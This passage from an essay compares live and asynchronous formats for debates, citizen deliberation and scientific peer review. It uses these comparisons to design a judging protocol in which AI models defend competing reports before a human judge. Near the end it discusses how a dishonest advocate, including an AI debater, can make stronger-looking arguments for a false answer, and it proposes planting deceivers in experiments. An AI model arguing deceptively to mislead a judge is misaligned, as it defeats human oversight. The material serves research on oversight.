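One critic argued online that live debate lets through errors that the other side would catch if everyone filed their claims in advance. The critic's example was Miller's claim that a mutation called N501Y would appear if researchers grew the virus in mice engineered to carry a human receptor. Miller had confused these mice with an ordinary laboratory strain. Alexander calls this a very minor point and about the only mistake Miller made in 15 hours. Miller admitted the mistake during the debate, as soon as he noticed it.

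The judges therefore knew about the error before they decided, and earlier filing could at most have exposed it sooner, though even that is uncertain. If the claim was on the slides, the other side had ten days to spot it. If Miller made it only while speaking, a filing rule would have helped only by forbidding new claims in the session or by giving him time to check his memory before he answered. Answering in writing would quite plausibly have protected him from the error, since he confused two similar things, as people do when they talk fast.

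Putting something in writing also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it in time. Miller relied partly on a published analysis of the virus's early lineages that gave odds of 99 to 1 for two separate jumps from animals to people. Someone later found a coding error, and the odds dropped to 6 to 1.

A searchable text would have made the biggest difference to people who came to the debate afterwards. The critic, or someone using the same list of arguments, kept reposting the mouse error without mentioning Miller's correction, which was somewhere in 15 hours of video. In his summary, Alexander wrote that Miller had said cats could not catch Covid-19, when Miller had said that they very rarely die of it. A reader who knew that cats do catch the disease began to doubt both Miller's other claims and the judges.

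### The same argument by email

After the verdict, Alexander exchanged about 100 emails with Wilf and Miller over several weeks while he revised his article. This was the closest thing to the text debate Wilf wanted, and he made some progress in it. Alexander had first treated the market outbreak as 10,000 to 1 evidence for a natural origin. He divided this by four because Wilf persuaded him that the virus could have jumped from animals elsewhere in the city, and by another five mainly because Wilf was so sure. These changes reduced the factor twentyfold, to 500, but Alexander remained about 90% confident in a natural origin.

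Wilf (2024) complained in *COVID origins debate*, his published reply of 1 April, that Alexander had not found time to understand Rootclaim's analysis. He wrote that the emails dealt mostly with factual corrections and with rules of thumb that he thought mistaken. Unlike a live session, the exchange had no time limit. Alexander gave up because each side kept asking for small changes and he decided he would go crazy if he continued. He published the article knowing that some misrepresentations remained.

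The emails were not a fair test of text debate, because Alexander had already watched the sessions, knew who had won, and was editing an article rather than judging a contest. Still, given time to explain, Wilf persuaded Alexander, a careful reader, to revise one important number, though not to change his overall conclusion.

### One verdict and no answer to check it against

The judges' accuracy can't be measured here because people still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. Around the time of the verdict, a group of skilled forecasters put the chance of a natural origin at 75%, and a survey of 168 scientists also leaned that way. The forecasters had used the debate as one of their sources, so their estimate was not fully independent of it. Weissman (2026), in a draft dated August, still disputed the evidence from the seafood market and considered a laboratory origin much more probable.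 On the Manifold prediction market, the probability of a laboratory origin has fallen as low as 25%, and the market may stay open until 2040.

The agreement between the judges is also weaker evidence than two votes might suggest. Before the debate, Miller guessed that a fair judge would vote for natural origin with a probability of 80%. If the judges' votes were independent, he reasoned, the chance that both would vote against him was

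0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

But both judges watched the same sessions, so a brilliant or terrible performance that swayed one would probably sway the other. In the extreme case where they always voted alike, his risk of losing would have been 20%. For the same reason, if Miller's fluency did mislead van Treuren, Stansifer's vote offers little reassurance that the verdict was right.

The debate showed that two opponents who disagreed completely could agree on judges, and that $10,000 could buy two long written decisions that outsiders could examine. A single debate can't show how often this format favours the better speaker, or what the judges would have decided from text alone. Wilf offered to debate Miller again, but Miller declined. A rematch would not have been a clean comparison anyway, because each man would already have known the other's best arguments.

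## Citizens deliberating online, live and on forums

Political scientists have compared live and asynchronous discussion by having ordinary citizens discuss public policy. A council consulting residents online faces the same choice, between a scheduled session that many people can't attend and a forum they can visit at any hour. In a small experiment run in November 2013 and published in 2015, Strandberg and Berg of Åbo Akademi University in Finland found that the asynchronous discussions were better.

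### Fifty people in four conditions

The 50 participants discussed online, either live or asynchronously, whether same-sex couples should have the right to adopt. In each format, some were identifiable and others anonymous. Asynchronous discussion clearly had the most positive effect on quality. Identifiability had only a weak effect, and the two factors had one weak interaction, meaning that the effect of one depended slightly on the other. The published summary does not give the size of the advantage of asynchronous discussion.

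With four conditions, each has about 12 people. Comparing 25 people with 25 others would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were large, roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. (The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person.) An interaction between timing and anonymity would have to be about twice that size to be detected as reliably. The experiment can therefore support the claim that timing made a big difference to these discussions, but it can't show that anonymity makes none. Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only large estimates pass the statistical test.

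Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the participants as independent, although one rude or thoughtful person can change a whole discussion. Some people also dropped out at the last moment, which left the conditions uneven. If a fixed starting time put some of them off, the live groups may have lost a particular kind of participant. According to *Online Deliberation of Swedish-speaking Finns 2013*, the archive entry for the data, the researchers used whoever was available rather than a random sample.

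### How researchers score a discussion

The quality of a discussion is harder to measure than a judge's accuracy. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025) calls quality subjective and says it depends on cultural background, engagement and the type of discussion. Many researchers use the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. Coders read each speech and rate features such as how well the speaker justifies a position and how respectfully they treat others.

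In *Measuring the ‘deliberative quality’ of an online experimental mini-public*, Smith, Wales and colleagues (2009) piloted the index on an internet forum and found that parts of it did not transfer well. They settled on a simpler scheme that records who takes part and codes each post for its justification, its respect for the groups under discussion, and its respect and reciprocity towards other participants. Reciprocity here means responding to one another's reasons instead of posting separate monologues.

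In *Empowering local citizens*, Gianola, Wyss and colleagues (2023) scored posts by computer for *integrative complexity*, using a dictionary of words that signal it. The score should rise when a writer considers several viewpoints and connects them. In an earlier study, the score correlated at 0.57 with human coders' ratings on the Discourse Quality Index, so the two measures share only about a third of their variation.

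Slow discussion could raise any of these scores. *Anonymity and Asynchronicity as Key Design Dimensions* argues on theoretical grounds that reciprocity requires people to listen widely and carefully, and that anonymous, asynchronous discussion is likely to serve this best. The Finnish results support its claim about asynchronicity much more strongly than its claim about anonymity.

Time to think may not be enough by itself, though. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people prepared for a group discussion by writing alone and others by talking through their views with an AI. The AI dialogue raised scores on the Discourse Quality Index by 0.31 standard deviations compared with no such preparation, and the improvement came from groups whose members disagreed. Solitary writing helped only the best-prepared participants. An experiment the size of the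 Finnish one would miss an effect of 0.31 standard deviations about four times in five.

### Losing the thread in live chat

Some of the advantage of slow discussion in Finland may come from the weaknesses of live online discussion. Stromer-Galley, Bryant and Bimber (2015) compared live chat with speech in *Context and Medium Matter*. They randomly assigned 70 American students to groups of seven. Half the groups met around a table and half typed. They discussed clean air policy and police searches for an average of 93 minutes. The researchers lost some recordings and a transcript, so they analysed four groups of each kind. They called a disagreement bold if the speaker did not soften it with a phrase such as "I agree, but".

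Students in the chat groups swore more than those who met in person, but they disagreed less often, less boldly and for fewer turns. One face-to-face group had 40 bold disagreements and another had 18, while no chat group had more than 14. Earlier research had suggested that anonymity would make people more confrontational online.

Much of the difficulty came from several conversations running at once. In one chat, a student wrote "I don't think that's true" after remarks by others about Earth Day, foreign attitudes to pollution and the history of American transport. It was hard to tell which remark he meant, and nobody asked. In another group, a student who had been arguing against passenger searches complained, "I am getting too confused." Two groups resorted to voting to find out what everyone thought. One of them spent 28% of its turns on votes and hardly discussed the differences they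 revealed.

With four groups on each side, a single argumentative group can account for much of the difference. Bold disagreement also isn't always useful. In the group with 40 instances, one student said that alcoholics function as well as other people, another replied "No" without giving a reason, and the conversation moved on. Stromer-Galley and colleagues also had trouble telling whether some chat messages expressed disagreement, so they may have missed a few disagreements.

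Even so, the two experiments together suggest that live text can be worse than both speech and slower writing. Neither experiment compared all three, but Stromer-Galley and colleagues cite earlier work that found chat less coherent than email or threaded message boards. Live chat gives an organiser a written record, but it may not combine the benefits of talking and writing. A debate between two advocates is easier to follow than a chat among seven people, though, particularly if the advocates take fixed turns.

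### Who keeps taking part

People drop out of forums. Gianola and colleagues ran an asynchronous platform for three weeks in June and July 2021 in Köniz, a Swiss municipality of 43,000 people. Residents used it to write the questionnaire for an official online tool that matches voters with election candidates. They could log in at any time, under pseudonyms based on Swiss mountains.

| What people did | Number | Share of the 9,000 invited |
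|---|---|---|
| Logged in at least once | 1,437 | 16.0% |
| Rated at least one theme or question | 1,079 | 12.0% |
| Reviewed another person's proposal | 579 | 6.4% |
| Visited more than once | 416 | 4.6% |
| Wrote at least one comment | 201 | 2.2% |
| Proposed or revised a question | 108 | 1.2% |

These are good figures for such a forum. About 40% of the 1,079 people who rated something neither reviewed nor wrote anything. Lurkers, as such silent readers are known, often make up two thirds of an online forum's users.

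*Asynchronous deliberation online*, a conference paper by Gianola, Bächtiger and colleagues, frames the worry about such forums as a choice between the wisdom of the crowd and the "dictate of a privileged few". The results from Köniz are fairly reassuring about privilege. Left-leaning and politically interested residents were more likely to join, but among those who joined, men and women contributed at similar rates, and people who distrusted local politics contributed more than others. The small number of commenters is less reassuring, since 201 people wrote all 867 comments. The platform limited their influence by sending each proposal to ten randomly chosen participants and keeping it only if a majority approved.

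Being able to choose when to take part did not make up for a lack of time. Other things being equal, people with full-time jobs had less than half the odds of contributing rather than just reading. Ruth also lacked time during the email debate, because she spent that week on other work.

A much larger British trial also found that few people joined in. In *Taking political engagement online*, Smith, John and Sturgis (2013) randomly assigned 6,009 members of a survey panel to discussion forums, to information alone or to a control group. The forums ran for ten days on each of two topics, youth antisocial behaviour and community relations. People given information alone could write posts but not see anyone else's, which let the researchers separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reading and reflecting. They report modest changes of opinion about antisocial behaviour among those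 who posted in the forums, but these people were a small, self-selected minority who made little use of the background information.

Comparing people who post with the whole control group would be misleading, because the control group includes many who would never have posted. The team's solution was to estimate who in the control group would have taken part if invited. In the simplest version of this method,

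effect on participants = average effect on everyone invited ÷ share who took part.

If opinions moved by half a point on average across everyone invited, and 10% took part, the effect on participants was five points. This assumes that the invitation alone changed nobody's mind.

Participation can be unequal in live discussions as well as slow ones. In the live online sessions studied by Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2021), in *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice*, women, non-white participants and people aged 65 or over posted fewer comments than others. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* found that asynchronous discussion seemed to make participation more equal between men and women than meeting in person did. *Inequalities in online discourse*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a field experiment with 520 people on Reddit that addressed the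 more general problem of a small active group dominating while most people stay silent. According to the science news service idw, the researchers recommend capping the number of comments, among other measures.

A debate already has such a cap, because each side gets one speech per turn. Its equivalent of a lurker is an advocate or judge who stops replying, and that can distort a comparison between formats. Suppose an organiser starts 100 live debates and 100 slow ones. All the live debates finish, and the judges get 72 right. Participants abandon 40 of the slow ones, and the judges get 48 of the remaining 60 right, or 80%. Delay appears to have raised accuracy by eight percentage points. But if the abandoned debates were hard ones that judges would have got right only half the time, accuracy across all 100 would have been

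(48 + 20) ÷ 100 = 68%,

four points worse than live. The New York University judge who put off confusing debates suggests that this could easily happen.

### Adding AI to the discussion

AI participants might keep a slow discussion going. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students held nine asynchronous discussions over four days. In discussions among people alone, 63% of participants never received a reply, compared with 27% when AI agents took part and 21% when those agents had individual personas. With agents present, the students' own contributions also covered a wider range of ideas, and the average similarity between them fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. This is more interesting than the extra replies, which are partly to be expected when agents write in the thread. However, nine discussions across three conditions is a small sample.

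No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to either live or asynchronous discussion. Researchers have mostly varied the mediator or the medium. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares live-chat disputes that had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Finnish trial in which people met in person, talked by video with a human moderator, or used an online platform without a moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

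A faster mediator doesn't save participants much effort either. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. In a judged debate, these representatives may lose their earlier reasoning between turns, just as people forget theirs.

### Better arguments for a false answer

The Finnish participants' dispute over adoption was about values, so nobody can say whether they reached the right answer. Strandberg and Berg also did not plant a deceiver, as researchers have done in studies of lying by text chat. If the asynchronous groups gave fuller reasons and listened more carefully, that is valuable in a democracy, where citizens should understand why others disagree, but a debate judge needs the reasons to favour the truth.

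Felix's emails show how discussion quality can rise while the judge's accuracy falls. Suppose coders rate justification from 0 to 3. On the telephone, Ruth scores 2 and Felix, who read out a weak line about the pier, scores 1. By email, Ruth again scores 2, but Felix's account of the appendix scores 3. The average has risen from 1.5 to 2.5, so the delay would count as a success in a study of discussion quality. But Ruth has gone from leading by one point to trailing by one, and Ines is more likely to get the answer wrong.

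Participants' own ratings have the same weakness. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), people rated discussions with an AI moderator about as highly as those with a human one, including on whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Felix could also leave Ines with the impression that opposing arguments had been considered. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, by Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, found that online group discussion had almost twice the overall benefit of guided private reflection. The measures included satisfaction, emotions, knowledge of the issue and whether people felt they had changed their minds. Knowledge questions have right answers, but knowing more facts about immigration doesn't settle what the policy should be.

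Several of these measures would still be useful in a debate with a known answer, if researchers recorded them separately for the honest and dishonest sides.

| Measure from deliberation research | What to record in a judged debate |
|---|---|
| Justification | How well each side supports its claims, scored by coders who don't know which side is true |
| Reciprocity | Whether each speech answers the opponent's latest point |
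| Sustained disagreement | How many turns a disputed point lasts, and who drops it |
| Participation | Late turns, missed turns and abandoned debates |
| Change of opinion | How far the judge's probability moves towards the true answer |

Reciprocity is probably the most useful of these measures, because a judge can treat a missing answer as evidence. Integrative complexity is a poor measure for advocates like Felix, whose job is to defend one side rather than reconcile two, but researchers could apply it to the judge's written reasons.

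*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) offers a better model for studying accuracy than the forums do. Sixty people answered 42 two-option medical questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some then discussed the questions in live chat in groups of three before answering again, while the rest answered again alone. Researchers could add a third condition in which groups hold the same discussions over several days, and put a deceiver in half of the live groups and half of the slower ones.

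## Peer review with and without a meeting

Funding agencies and scientific conferences ask experts to judge work whose value they cannot check against a known answer, and many of these judgments no longer involve a meeting. In a *panel*, reviewers score applications alone, then meet to discuss them and give final scores. In *written discussion*, common at machine learning conferences, reviewers submit their reviews, the authors reply, and the reviewers exchange messages before anyone decides. In *distributed review*, applicants for the same grant score one another's proposals separately, and the funder combines the scores.

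All three start with reviewers judging the work on their own. The reviewers then discuss it live, discuss it slowly in writing or don't discuss it at all. They have the same job as Ines, but there are several of them and they can influence one another.

### From the meeting room to the telephone

The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organises reviews for funders, moved one research programme from face-to-face to telephone panels in 2011 and changed little else. *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application* (Gallo, Carpenter and Glisson, 2013) compared about 1,600 applications from the two years before the move and the two years after.

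| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Face to face | Face to face | Telephone | Telephone |
| Applications | 669 | 291 | 347 | 297 |
| Average score (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Applications per panel | 28 | 18 | About 15 | 20 |
| Minutes of discussion per application | 23 | 29 | 19 | 22 |

The scores hardly changed. Telephone panels scored slightly more generously than the 2010 panels, but not significantly more so than the 2009 panels. They also spent seven to ten minutes less on each application than the 2010 panels. The 2009 panels were quick too, but they had more applications to review. Gallo and colleagues found no correlation between a panel's discussion time and its average scores.

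Reviewers agreed closely in all four years, with a correlation of 0.84 to 0.87 between their scores for the same application. But they entered those scores after hearing the same discussion, so the figure doesn't show how closely they would have agreed without it. The comparison also wasn't randomised. About half the reviewers changed each year, and in 2010 and 2012 the programme screened out some applicants before the full review.

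Carpenter and colleagues at the same institute then compared scores from before and after discussion. According to the institute's summary, *New study improves understanding of best practices in peer-review of research proposals* (2015), the shifts were small on average, and slightly smaller by telephone, but they moved at least 10% of applications across the funding line in both settings. Discussion often made scores worse. These results show that discussion affects which applications get funded, but not that it improves the choice, because random changes in scores would also move some applications across the line.

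*A retrospective analysis of the peer review* covers more than 75,000 proposals to the European Union's Marie Curie programme and finds that moving from in-person to virtual meetings had little effect on the outcome. *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer?* concludes that little firm evidence supports the common view that face-to-face panels are the "gold standard". Neither finding is evidence about delay, because people on a telephone or video call still answer one another within seconds.

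### Four panels with the same applications

A funder normally sends each application to one panel, so nobody learns what another panel would have decided. For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewers and formed three panels that met in person and one that met by video. The panels drew on the same 25 cancer research applications. Before each meeting, three of the panel's reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and the panel discussed only the half with the best scores.

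Discussion within each panel narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores from about 1.9 points to 0.9. Pier and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when scores match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance.

| | Three reviewers, before discussion | Three reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
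|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

An application by "Molloy" (a pseudonym) shows how this can happen. Its average score before the meeting was 3.0 in both of two panels. In one panel, the three reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that there were "pretty serious concerns" and that 4 was a very good score. One reviewer changed to 5, and the other two immediately followed. In the other panel, the reviewers' average stayed at 3.0.

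Panels whose members challenged one another's scores more often also changed their scores more often, with a correlation of 0.98. That figure comes from only eight data points, and Pier and colleagues warn against reading much into it. Merely explaining one's own scores had no such effect.

Discussion fairly clearly didn't make the panels agree with one another. The evidence that it made them disagree more is weaker. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between panels grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points (p = 0.051). But a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well, so the scores before discussion were bound to be fairly close. The first column of the table includes applications that no panel discussed, and without them, agreement between panels was already about zero before the meeting.

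### How agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose an application deserves a 3 on a scale where lower is better, and the reviewers in each of two panels score it 2, 3 and 4. Both panels' averages are correct. Then the most enthusiastic reviewer in the first panel persuades the others to give it a 2, and the harshest reviewer in the second persuades the others to give it a 4. The reviewers within each panel now agree, but both panels' averages are wrong by a point.

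Averaging reviewers' scores works because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. If the reviewers adopt one person's opinion during discussion, they adopt that person's mistake too. Discussion can still help when one reviewer knows something decisive, such as a flaw in the method that the others missed. Agreement can rise in either case, so a rise alone doesn't show whether discussion made the judgment more accurate.

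*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that found the same pattern among pairs of medical care reviewers. After discussion, the two members of a pair agreed more with each other but no more with reviewers from other pairs.

Some of the agreement in NIH panels comes from a voting rule. After the discussion, the three assigned reviewers announce their scores, and other members are expected to vote between the lowest and the highest. Anyone who votes outside this range has to tell the panel. The NIH Center for Scientific Review's *Reviewer Surveys* (2024) found that, in meetings with both in-person and remote reviewers, 84% of in-person reviewers usually felt comfortable voting outside the range, compared with 73% of remote reviewers. In-person reviewers were also more likely to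 say that they usually contributed to the discussion (71% against 46%). Reviewers' preferences helped decide who attended in person, so attending remotely may not have caused these differences.

### Who speaks first in a written discussion

Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether the first person to write in a discussion sways the others toward their opinion, an effect they call *herding*. They ran the experiment at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference, without telling the reviewers. Authors had 12 days to reply to the initial reviews before the discussion opened, and senior reviewers made the final decision.

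The researchers chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and on which the reviewers disagreed. For about half of the papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join. For the rest, they reversed the order. The organisers gave the opener two days before telling the other reviewers that the discussion was open.

| | Positive reviewer asked to open | Negative reviewer asked to open |
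|---|---|---|
| Discussions opened by the most positive reviewer | 53% | 9% |
| Discussions opened by the most negative reviewer | 15% | 59% |
| Opener's average first score (1 to 6, 6 is best) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in the opener's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change in all reviewers' average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The experiment found no evidence of herding. The difference in acceptance was in the opposite direction to what herding predicts, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Based on the 95% confidence interval, a positive opener could raise the acceptance rate by at most one percentage point. The request changed who opened in only about 44% of discussions, so actually switching openers could have about twice the effect, which would still be small.

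Reviewers did influence one another. Their scores converged by about the same amount in both groups, and the openers moved towards the average instead of pulling it towards themselves. This may be because everyone had already written a review. Someone who has already given a score and reasons for it is harder to sway than someone who hears another opinion first, as GPT-4.1 did when it took turns with Claude. But every group in the experiment wrote initial reviews, so it can't show that those reviews prevented herding.

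Earlier research did find that the first proposal in a group discussion had an unusual influence, but in some of those studies people chose whether to speak first, and those who did may have been more forceful in general. Stelmakh and colleagues only tested discussions opened by the most positive or most negative reviewer. The papers under review also had no known correct verdict, so a discussion without herding could still have reached the wrong decision.

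### Changing a score after the author replies

Authors often complain that reviewers ignore their replies. At NeurIPS 2016, another machine learning conference, reviewers changed their scores in only about 10% of reviews after authors responded. One possible reason is *anchoring*, the tendency to adjust too little from a first estimate. If judges anchor, asking Ines for a provisional verdict on Monday would make it harder for Ruth to change Ines's mind on Friday.

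In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 108 computer scientists, mostly doctoral students. Each reviewed a fake paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products in online shops. The paper's main result appeared in an animated graph. Half of the participants saw the animation, and the other half saw only its first frame, which made the result look much weaker. After that second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the working animation and let them revise their scores.

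Blaming a technical fault was clever. If the authors had made the mistake, reviewers might reasonably have marked them down for carelessness even after a correction, and those lower scores would have looked like anchoring.

| | First score, frozen graph | Revised score | Score from those who saw the animation from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

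Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring. The revised scores for the evidence matched the other group's almost exactly, and the revised overall scores closed about three quarters of the gap. Yet only 15 of the 54 reviewers who saw the correction changed their overall score. A low rate of change at a real conference is therefore weak evidence of stubbornness, because many corrections may not matter enough to a reviewer to be worth a full point.

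The sample was too small to rule out mild anchoring. Among the least confident reviewers, with only 13 in each group, the revised overall score averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for those who saw the animation from the start. The correction also came within a 30-minute video call, while the reviewers still remembered the paper. At ICML, authors had 12 days to answer. A reviewer who has forgotten the details by then may hold on to the score because it is easiest to remember. The experiment didn't test this, and its reviewers had no reason to defend their first judgment, since nobody had blamed them for it.

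### Applicants who score one another

Astronomers developed distributed review to allocate telescope time. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) tried it alongside its usual panels and found that distributed reviewers agreed with one another about as well as panel reviewers did, to within five percentage points. ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, adopted it for most proposals in 2021. Each reviewer ranks ten proposals and can then read the other reviewers' anonymous comments and revise the ranking. This keeps part of a written discussion without requiring anyone to reply.

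*An experiment with Distributed Peer Review* (Denecke, 2025) describes how the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, reviewed the same 140 humanities and social science proposals with and without a panel meeting in 2024. For the review without a meeting, the 323 applicants each had at least six weeks to review four or five short, anonymised proposals, so every proposal received nine or ten reviews. Meanwhile, foundation staff shortlisted 70 proposals, and a panel assessed them and met to discuss 42. The foundation funded the proposals selected by each method.

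| | Distributed review | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals recommended | 10 | 11 |
| Recommended by both | 3 | 3 |
| Total time spent | 1,763 hours | 279 hours |
| Time needed | About 6 weeks | 13 to 14 weeks, then a meeting |

The two methods shared three choices, only somewhat more than the 0.8 or so expected if both had picked at random. They agreed more on which proposals were good than on which were best. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which evaluated the trial, reports in *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* that eight of the ten distributed choices reached the last stage of the panel's process, compared with about three expected by chance.

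Distributed review took over six times as many hours in total but less than half the calendar time, because the applicants all worked at once. An asynchronous debate is slow because each debater has to wait for the other to reply, and distributed review has no replies to wait for. RoRI says a trial by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, also more than halved the review time.

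But the reviewers couldn't correct one another's misunderstandings. *Applicants as reviewers*, the full evaluation of the German trial, lists the lack of discussion as a disadvantage, along with the work for applicants and doubts about their expertise. In interviews reported by Stafford (2025), people valued the panel's discussion but worried that persuasive arguments or dominant personalities could sway it. One panel member said that how people presented themselves "did make a great difference". Saar Wilf had the same complaint about the live debate on Covid-19.

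### What ten separate opinions are worth

The funder has to rely on averaging instead of discussion. If *r* is the correlation between two single reviews of the same proposal, the reliability of an average of *k* reviews is

reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* quotes UKRI figures in which consistency rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *r* = 0.18, the formula gives 0.40 and 0.66. Adding reviewers would therefore produce nearly all of the improvement, even if the reviewers themselves became no better.

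The published figures for the German trial conflict. Stafford's slides attribute 19% of the variation in scores to differences between proposals and 9% to differences between reviewers. *Applicants as reviewers* gives almost the reverse, 9% for proposals and 20% for reviewers. Using 19% as *r* in the formula gives an average of ten reviews a reliability of about 0.70, which would suggest that distributed review is reasonably consistent. Using 9% gives about 0.49, which would suggest that its consistency is rather poor.

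Both sources report that when the researchers simulated 500 repeats by drawing new samples from the reviews they had, an average of only 5.5 of the ten winners won again. No proposal won every time, and 74% of all proposals won at least once. Much of the choice among good proposals was evidently luck. The panel's choice may have been no more stable, but nobody ran a second panel to check.

### Marking down a rival

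An applicant who reviews competitors has a reason to be unfair. Suppose a funder has ten grants to award, and Ruth's proposal is in tenth place with Felix's just behind it. Felix's proposal scores 6.8 on a scale where 9 is best. Ruth's ten reviewers would honestly give her 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and one of the 7s is Felix's.

The Volkswagen Foundation ranked proposals by a *trimmed mean*, an average that leaves out extreme scores, in this case the highest and the lowest.

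| Felix's score for Ruth | Ordinary average | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (honest) | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.75 |

If Felix is honest, Ruth gets the last grant under either method. If he gives her a 1, she falls below 6.8 and he gets it. Trimming reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it, because removing Felix's 1 means the honest 5 now counts. With trimming, he also has no reason to go as low as 1, since a 5 would lower Ruth's average just as much and look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

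Felix would need luck to be assigned a particular rival, however. Each proposal in the German trial received about ten reviews, and its team wrote about ten, so the chance that a team reviewed the rival just above it was about 10 in 139, or 7%. Anonymous proposals make a rival harder to identify, but a cheat can mark down every proposal instead. If everyone did this equally, the ranking would stay the same, but if only some people do it, the proposals that happen to get more of these reviewers lose out.

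Funders have several ways to fight this:

- They can collect more reviews per proposal, so that each one counts for less. This adds work and leaves the incentive in place.
- They can reward applicants whose rankings come close to the group's, as Merrifield and Saari suggested for telescope time in 2009. Felix would then pay for an odd score, but so would an honest reviewer who saw a flaw that everyone else had missed.
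- They can divide the applicants into two groups with separate budgets and have each group review the other. Felix would gain nothing by marking down a proposal in the other group. But if one group had much better proposals, good ones would lose to weaker ones elsewhere.
- They can ask reviewers to predict the average score as well as give their own. Someone who predicts a 7 and awards a 3 may be cheating, or may just know that the opinion is unpopular.

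The German trial included that last question, and reviewers' predictions were close to the real averages. They had a good idea of what others would think, but this doesn't show whether the question discouraged cheating. There is little evidence on cheating itself. Stafford, summarizing the interviews, mentions "some evidence of gaming" without saying how much, and applicants remained worried about it. None of the trials described here compared results with and without a countermeasure, so the case for each countermeasure is mostly theoretical.

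A meeting offers some protection, because Felix would have to defend his 5 to people who had read the same proposal. But he could also use the meeting to talk them down to his score. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* preliminarily concludes that the method will not completely replace panels but could suit selected types of funding. Interviewees in the trial suggested following distributed review with a panel.

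### What stands in for the truth

A debate about a science-fiction story has an answer that researchers can check. A grant application does not, so these studies use substitutes.

| Substitute | Where it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among reviewers | Gallo, Pier, UKRI, Volkswagen | Reviewers can share a prejudice or talk one another into a mistake |
| Repeat panels or simulated repeats | Pier, Volkswagen | A method can make the same mistake every time |
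| A match with the usual panel | ESO, Volkswagen | The panel may be wrong |
| Later papers and citations | None of these studies | Funding itself helps people to publish |
| A planted error | Liu | One artificial paper, with no one defending the error |

Comparing separate panels is a better test of reliability than measuring agreement within one panel, because members of separate panels can't persuade one another. Two panels can disagree because at least one misjudged the application or because they value different things. Disagreement can also be harmless. If there is money for ten of twenty equally good proposals, two perfect panels could choose entirely different ones. Panels that agree may still share a preference for safe projects or famous methods.

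Later citations at least come from outside the review process. Gallo and colleagues called for research on whether the funded projects were productive. But comparing funded projects with rejected ones would measure the effect of the money as well as the quality of the judgment, and fashionable subjects also attract more citations. The German trial allows a slightly fairer comparison, because seven projects won money only through distributed review and eight only through the panel. Researchers could follow both groups for a few years. However, fifteen projects are only enough to show a very large difference, and the comparison would leave out good proposals that both methods rejected.

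The fake paper comes closest to providing a correct answer to check scores against. Liu and colleagues didn't know what score it deserved, but reviewers who had seen the fault corrected should, on average, give the same score as reviewers who had never seen the fault.

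## Designing and testing a judging protocol with delayed turns

Suppose a water company wants to know why a pump controller shut down. It has two AI-written reports, both based on the same 400 pages of logs and maintenance files. One correctly attributes the shutdown to a software update, and the other attributes it to a worn pressure sensor. Ines, an engineer who hasn't read the files, has a week to decide which report is right. Nobody has tested a complete protocol for a problem like hers, but there is some evidence for most of the parts.

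Copies of the same model defend the two reports. In experiments with versions of Claude 2, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* found that judge accuracy depended heavily on how evenly matched the debaters were. If a strong model defended one report and a weak model the other, Ines might learn only which model was stronger.

| | Each advocate, by noon | Ines, in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
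| Monday | Submits an opening of up to 1,000 words | Reads both openings and sends questions |
| Wednesday | Submits a reply of up to 500 words | Reads both replies and sends questions |
| Friday | Submits a last reply of up to 500 words | Reads both, rereads everything and decides |
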